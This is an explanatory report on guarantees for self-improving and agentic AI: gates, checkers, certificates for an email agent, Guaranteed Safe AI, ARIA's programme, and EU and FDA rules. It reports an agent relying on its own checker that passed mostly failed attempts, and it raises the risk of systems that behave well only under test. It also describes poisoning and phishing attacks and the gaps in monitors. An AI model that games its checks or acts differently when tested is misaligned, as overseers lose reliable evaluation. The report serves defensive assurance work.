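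After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tested tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best SWE-bench agent descended from two versions that had scored lower than their parents. A gate that required an improvement at every step would have rejected both. Agents also did worse in a comparison run that kept only the latest working version.

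The gains extended beyond the benchmark used for selection, since the agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot. But coding scores don't measure safety. Zhang and colleagues warn that changes made to raise a benchmark score could introduce vulnerabilities, and that the loop could amplify misalignment over generations. They ran the agents in a sandbox and found no harmful behaviour.

The system's language models stayed frozen, and only the software around them changed. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that audits should therefore track this software as well as the weights. They suspect that rewriting the software can extend a frozen model's abilities, but have not run the experiment that would test this.

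Robotics research gives mixed evidence on how strict a gate should be. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot agent that got worse within a few rounds when it accepted every revision. When each revision had to beat the current version, the success rate rose from 51% to 67%. In another simulation, a very cautious gate rejected every update, and the robot learned better when it accepted them all.

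### Checkers that lose their accuracy

A gate's error rate can rise even if the gate stays the same, because the system it checks keeps changing. Luo and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to grasp. At first the robot mostly misses the object, so a detector that registers whether the object left the table is informative. A more skilled robot may lift the object every time but squeeze hard enough to damage it, which the detector doesn't register.

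*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of checkers used in training language models, finds that learned checkers and those a system makes for itself lose accuracy as the system changes. The evidence is weaker for checkers that compare answers with a reference solution. Random errors mostly slow learning, but if a system can learn to produce wrong answers that the checker accepts, its progress may stall or collapse.

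Luo and colleagues report a severe case from SEAR, a study of simulated robots by Wang and colleagues. In one run, an agent saved a program for judging whether attempts succeeded and kept using it. Of the 699 later attempts that the program marked as successful, 91% had failed. The run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for related runs without the program. With so few runs, the difference may have other causes.

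The 91% counts only the attempts that the checker passed, and this share depends on how often the robot succeeds. Suppose a checker recognises every success but also passes half of all failures. About 5% of its approvals are wrong if the robot succeeds in nine attempts out of ten, but about 90% are wrong if it succeeds in one out of twenty. A checker that seemed adequate on easy tasks can therefore be useless on hard ones.

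Some gates fail without anyone noticing. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a self-improving detector of faked medical images whose acceptance test contained a five-character programming error. The error made the old and new versions tie on every proposal, and the gate accepted ties, so every proposal passed for a batch of runs. The main evaluation used different code, and its results looked normal. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) reports on a platform where a language model judged whether training data was varied enough to use. The developers had assumed this gate worked because it always returned a score. The paper recommends measuring how often a gate accepts bad changes and rejects good ones.

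When a system replaces an outdated checker, the new checker also needs a gate. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) points out that a revised checker cannot be judged by its own standard, and that accepting more updates does not show it is better. Luo and colleagues recommend judging it by outcomes that the system cannot rewrite, such as separate physical trials or human review. They describe one system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, that adopts a new checker only if it beats the old one on a fixed set of cases with known answers. Such a set can also become less useful over time, because a system that repeatedly uses the same cases for selection may end up fitting those cases rather than the task.

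## What several certificates establish together

A developer could obtain separate guarantees against altered inputs, tampered training data, harmful sequences of actions and bad updates. Whether these guarantees protect a real system depends on how they work in combination.

### Four guarantees for an email agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle its email. A small classifier labels each incoming message "phishing" or "safe". A language model reads the messages labeled "safe" and can open files, write replies and forward mail. The company trains both models partly on outside data, such as messages the public has reported as phishing, and updates them every week.

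The agent has one guarantee of each kind:

- **Robustness.** A program tries every change of one character in a message and confirms that the classifier's label stays the same. A message of 1,000 characters has about 100,000 such variants, few enough to try them all on a small classifier.
- **Training.** The classifier is a vote among 100 shard models, so a limited number of changed training examples cannot alter its label for a message.
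- **Sequences.** A monitor blocks all mail to outside addresses once the agent has opened a customer file.
- **Updates.** A gate accepts a new version only if a statistical test certifies that it decides differently from the old one on at most 5% of ordinary mail.

| Guarantee | A failure that remains | Would another of the four prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | An attacker has planted a trigger phrase through the reported messages, and any phishing email with the phrase passes as safe | Yes, the vote would, if the attacker planted few enough examples |
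| Training | A new kind of phishing email fools the cleanly trained classifier, and the model obeys its request to forward a customer list | Yes, the monitor would |
| Sequences | The agent tells the accounts department that a fraudster's bank details are genuine | No |
| Updates | A flaw in the first version survives every update, because the gate only compares new versions with old ones | Only if another guarantee covers that flaw |

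The bank fraud needs no technical skill, and all four guarantees hold throughout. Someone posing as a supplier writes that the supplier has a new account. The message is polite and correctly spelled, so the classifier passes it. The model confirms the details in an internal email, and an employee pays. The training data was clean, the agent opened no customer file, and the last update changed nothing relevant.

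### When guarantees combine

Guarantees combine into a larger one only if they apply to the same weights and each supplies what the next assumes. For example, the vote certificate assumes that the company trained the 100 models as described, and a record of the training run can provide evidence of that.

Other pairs of certificates cannot be combined, although they appear compatible. Suppose the monitor used a classifier to recognise customer data instead of checking which file the agent had opened. The monitor would need the classifier's labels to be correct, but a robustness certificate proves only that they stay the same under permitted changes to the input. If the classifier labelled a customer list "no customer data", the certificate could still hold, and the monitor could let the list leave the company.

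The error probabilities of combined guarantees add up. If a dishonest training run passes inspection with a probability of at most 5%, and the test of an update errs with a probability of at most 5%, the chance that at least one of them goes wrong is at most 10%, however the two are related. Over a year of weekly updates, the 52 tests add up to 260%, which guarantees nothing. To keep the year's total at 5%, each test may err with a probability of only about 0.1%. The auditor then needs 136 decisions without a difference instead of 59. (Wu and colleagues' shrinking allowances do the same job for a run with no planned end.)

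The permitted changes add up too. If each version may differ from the one before on 5% of mail, then after four updates the agent may differ from the version the company first approved on 20% of mail. Comparing every update with that first version avoids this.

Multiplying the failure rates of components gives the failure rate of the whole system only when the components back each other up. Dalrymple and colleagues give the rule that if two redundant components each fail at a rate of at most 1/n, and their failures are independent, they fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². For example, two independent phishing filters that each miss one phishing message in 100 would both miss only one in 10,000. But filters trained on the same outside data tend to miss the same messages, and an attacker can keep rewriting a message until it passes both, so the pair might still miss one in 100.

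### Poisoned data and a misspelled message at once

An attacker might plant a few training examples and later misspell a word in the phishing email. A robustness certificate and a poisoning certificate together don't guarantee the result when both the message and the training data change, but the voting design makes it possible to prove a joint guarantee.

Suppose 80 of the 100 shard models label a message as phishing and 20 label it as safe. The vote withstands 29 changes to the training data alone, since "phishing" would still win by 51 to 49. The company then runs the one-character test on each shard model and finds that 70 of the 80 never change their answer. At worst, a one-character change reduces the vote to 70 to 30. Each changed training example can move one more vote, so "phishing" still wins by 51 to 49 after 19 changes. The message therefore keeps the label "phishing" under any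 one-character change combined with up to 19 insertions or deletions in the training data. *FullCert* presents a method meant to give a single model the same kind of combined guarantee.

The next Monday, the company retrains the shard models on new reports. The same message now gets 72 votes for "phishing" and 28 for "safe", so an ordinary test finds nothing wrong. But one misspelling changes 27 of the "phishing" votes to "safe", and the message is classified as safe by 55 votes to 45. Last week's certificate ruled out this error even with 19 poisoned examples. It still holds for the old models, but the company no longer uses them.

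The update gate doesn't help, because it allows a difference on 5% of mail and its sample contains ordinary messages, not misspelled phishing. So the company has to repeat the one-character test after each update. For other kinds of network, it could prove the property in advance for a whole region of weights, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do for accuracy. The proof would then apply after every update, provided a gate kept the weights inside that region.

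### Certificates for secret weights

A customer can tell that a certificate is outdated only if they know which weights it describes. Ammann points out in *Safeguarded AI*, a research plan from May 2026, that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe it concerns the system in question. This is difficult if the developer keeps the weights secret.

Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, present a system called PANDA that proves robustness without revealing the weights. It works as follows:

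1. The owner publishes a commitment to the weights, which reveals nothing about them.
2. The owner and the checker agree on the network's architecture, an input, a distance and the claim, for example that the score for "phishing" stays above the score for "safe".
3. The owner privately runs CROWN, which bounds the network's output with straight lines, as α,β-CROWN does.
4. The owner proves in zero knowledge that these lines are valid and that the arithmetic from the committed weights to the final bound is correct.

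The method is fast because PANDA searches for good lines outside the proof and only has to verify them inside it, which is easy. For example, the earlier bound of (z + 1)/2 on ReLU(z) for z between −1 and 1 can be checked by comparing the two at the endpoints, because ReLU only bends upwards. Both are 0 at −1 and 1 at 1. PANDA verifies its lines with a few such comparisons, using four for curved functions such as the sigmoid.

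The largest network had 2.9 million parameters. Producing a proof took five minutes and checking it took ten seconds. Earlier work on private proofs of fairness, a related property, could handle only about 100 parameters.

PANDA could therefore cover a classifier like the email agent's, but not its language model. Each proof covers one input, so five minutes per proof is acceptable for auditing sample messages but too slow for live mail. CROWN also never splits a problem into cases, so it will fail to certify some robust networks. Like the proofs of training, PANDA's proofs apply to a whole-number version of the network, which is not exactly the deployed one.

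To show which weights produced a customer's answer, the owner needs a separate proof for each answer, like those in the review by Xia and colleagues, because the commitment alone does not show this. If that proof and the certificate refer to the same commitment, together they show that the certified weights produced the answer. Updating the weights changes the commitment, so anyone can see that an earlier certificate no longer matches.

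### Carrying claims through development

Most evidence about AI systems consists of test results, which tend to stay in separate reports. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes a standard record for every safety claim, whether it rests on a proof or a test. The record contains the property, a description of it, the measurement method, the resulting value, the conditions and the evidence, including a hash of the model or dataset. One example records an image classifier's accuracy under a standard attack as 0.85.

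Rules determine what happens to a claim when developers change or combine parts of a system. For example, if a dataset contains no personal information, that claim is recorded as "true". After a model is trained on the dataset, the claim becomes a score for how well the model resists attempts to extract its training data. Software can automatically block a release if a required claim is missing or too weak.

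A rule for combining claims needs its own proof before its result counts as a guarantee. For models that vote, Zhao suggests taking the lowest of their robustness scores as a conservative estimate. Suppose three models each withstand an attack on 60 of 100 images, so that each fails on 40. If two models give the same wrong answer on each of 60 images, the vote is right on only the other 40. The rule then gives 0.6, but the true value is 0.4.

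For the email agent, a sound rule would delete the classifier's robustness claim after each retraining until someone had proved it again.

### One guarantee about effects in the world

The agent's four guarantees did not cover the bank fraud because none of them referred to payments or to what employees do. Guaranteed Safe AI is an attempt to state a single guarantee about such effects. It combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that checks whether, according to the model, the system meets the specification.

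Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the world model should include every potential future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate what could happen. They also argue that the specification should encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.

For the email agent, the specification might be that the probability of the agent causing a payment to a fraudster in any week is at most one in a million. The world model must then describe what employees do with the agent's messages. Nobody can predict this exactly, but the model can allow for the possibility that employees pay any account the agent has confirmed. The agent can't reliably tell which accounts are fraudulent, so to meet the specification it must not confirm bank details at all. The company can enforce this by limiting replies about payments to prewritten ones. The guarantee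 then covers the fraud, but the restriction makes the agent less useful.

A combined guarantee still depends on what the world model includes. If an AI agent tells a caller that the finance director is on holiday, a fraudster can use this to time a fake request in the director's name. A world model in which only confirmed bank details lead to payments would miss this risk.

Dalrymple and colleagues support their approach by pointing out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. They also argue that testing cannot rule out that a system recognises tests and behaves well only during them. Theory made bridges safer than trial and error could, but bridge engineers didn't face an opponent searching for gaps in their models.

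### The critics' case

Critics doubt that anyone can specify harm. They ask what formula would express that an AI system doesn't exploit human psychology. Even when the harm involves only software, proving that a program never corrupts its own memory is much easier than proving that it never triggers an unknown fault in someone else's server, because the second proof would require a description of the server that includes the fault.

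Supporters reply that a specification needn't define harm in general, because engineers can list the states that a system must not enter in a particular use. If there is a simple backup controller, it is enough to prove that the AI never brings the system into a state from which the backup can't recover. This is a good answer for a power grid or a vehicle, but not for an AI that sends email, because no backup controller can take back a message that someone has already read.

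Critics also object to the world model. Physicists know the basic laws that govern everyday matter, but nobody derives the behaviour of a cell or an office from them, and engineers rely on approximations that they adjust by experiment for each application. A model broad enough to be certainly correct may allow almost any outcome, in which case it can't be used to prove anything useful.

The reply is that a model has to be correct but not precise. "The temperature stays below 50 degrees" can be true and sufficient even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. A monitor can also compare events with the model's predictions and switch to a cautious fallback when they disagree. Every guarantee has assumptions, and checking them during operation is sensible, so some critics go too far when they say that nobody with a real guarantee would need such a monitor. But if the model is wrong, protection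 depends on the monitor detecting the error before it does damage.

The third objection is scale. Experts have had to work hard to verify even fairly small programs, and no verifier can handle a large language model. Supporters propose to verify a smaller controller, designed to make proofs feasible, and to have AI write the proofs, which a simple trusted program then checks. Progress in AI has strengthened this reply since 2024. The reply helps less with the other two objections, because a flawless proof can still be about the wrong specification. Ammann, who supports the approach, expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend more and more on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine.

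Critics also complain that supporters cite general-purpose AI when arguing that guarantees are urgent, but closed, well-understood settings when arguing that guarantees are feasible. Supporters accept that the approach does not solve every problem and present it as one method among several. This is reasonable, but it means that success in closed settings is weak evidence that the approach would work for an assistant that talks to anyone about anything.

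### How ARIA's programme changed

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed a programme called Safeguarded AI with £59 million. The original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed an AI "gatekeeper" that would model the consequences of another AI's actions and let it act only within verified limits. Researchers would demonstrate this on a task such as balancing an electricity grid. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, hoped to create a consensus that the most powerful AI should operate only under such guarantees.

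In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI models for the programme. Dalrymple says in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work to tools that AI agents can use to build models and proofs. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but the first round continues to its scheduled end.

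Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on cybersecurity and ends in late 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme is funding eight projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The projects' targets include software that confines AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices.

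HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, is a good precedent for this. Its verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Software also suits formal methods better than an office does, because a programming language can have exact rules.

ARIA attributes the changes to the speed of AI progress, not to a failure of the original idea, and Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices. But the new focus avoids the hardest objections. Eight successful projects would show that AI can help produce proofs about software with much less work, but not whether anyone can guarantee an agent's effects on people.

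### What regulators require

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include many used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement. An agent that answers a company's email would probably not qualify, but one that sorts job applications could. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components and adversarial examples. Since the article lists these threats separately, a robustness certificate alone would not address all of them.

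Article 15 does not require a proof against any of them. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. The *Article 15* guide from Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, lists documented error rates and robustness test reports among the ways to show compliance. A formal guarantee could be additional evidence, but the word "appropriate" leaves open how much evidence is enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

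A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Recital 128* page lists a new operating system or software architecture as changes that can require one. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the law makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider specified the changes at the first assessment. The recital describes such learning as automatic adaptation, so it is unclear whether the exception covers a company that retrains its system by hand each week.

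Providers were due to meet these requirements from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. According to the law firm Garrigues, the requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised guidance on planned changes to AI-enabled medical devices in December 2024. A manufacturer can submit a plan with its application and, once the FDA has authorised it, make the planned changes without applying again for each one. The guidance recommends that the plan describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. A plan for software that reads X-rays might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided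 the new version still finds a stated share of tumours in a separate test set.

The FDA's guidance also relies on tests and documentation rather than formal proof. Under either system, a developer can declare a narrow update and test it properly without proving that nothing else changed. In Usama and Qadir's experiments, however, most of the changed decisions were outside the declared scope.
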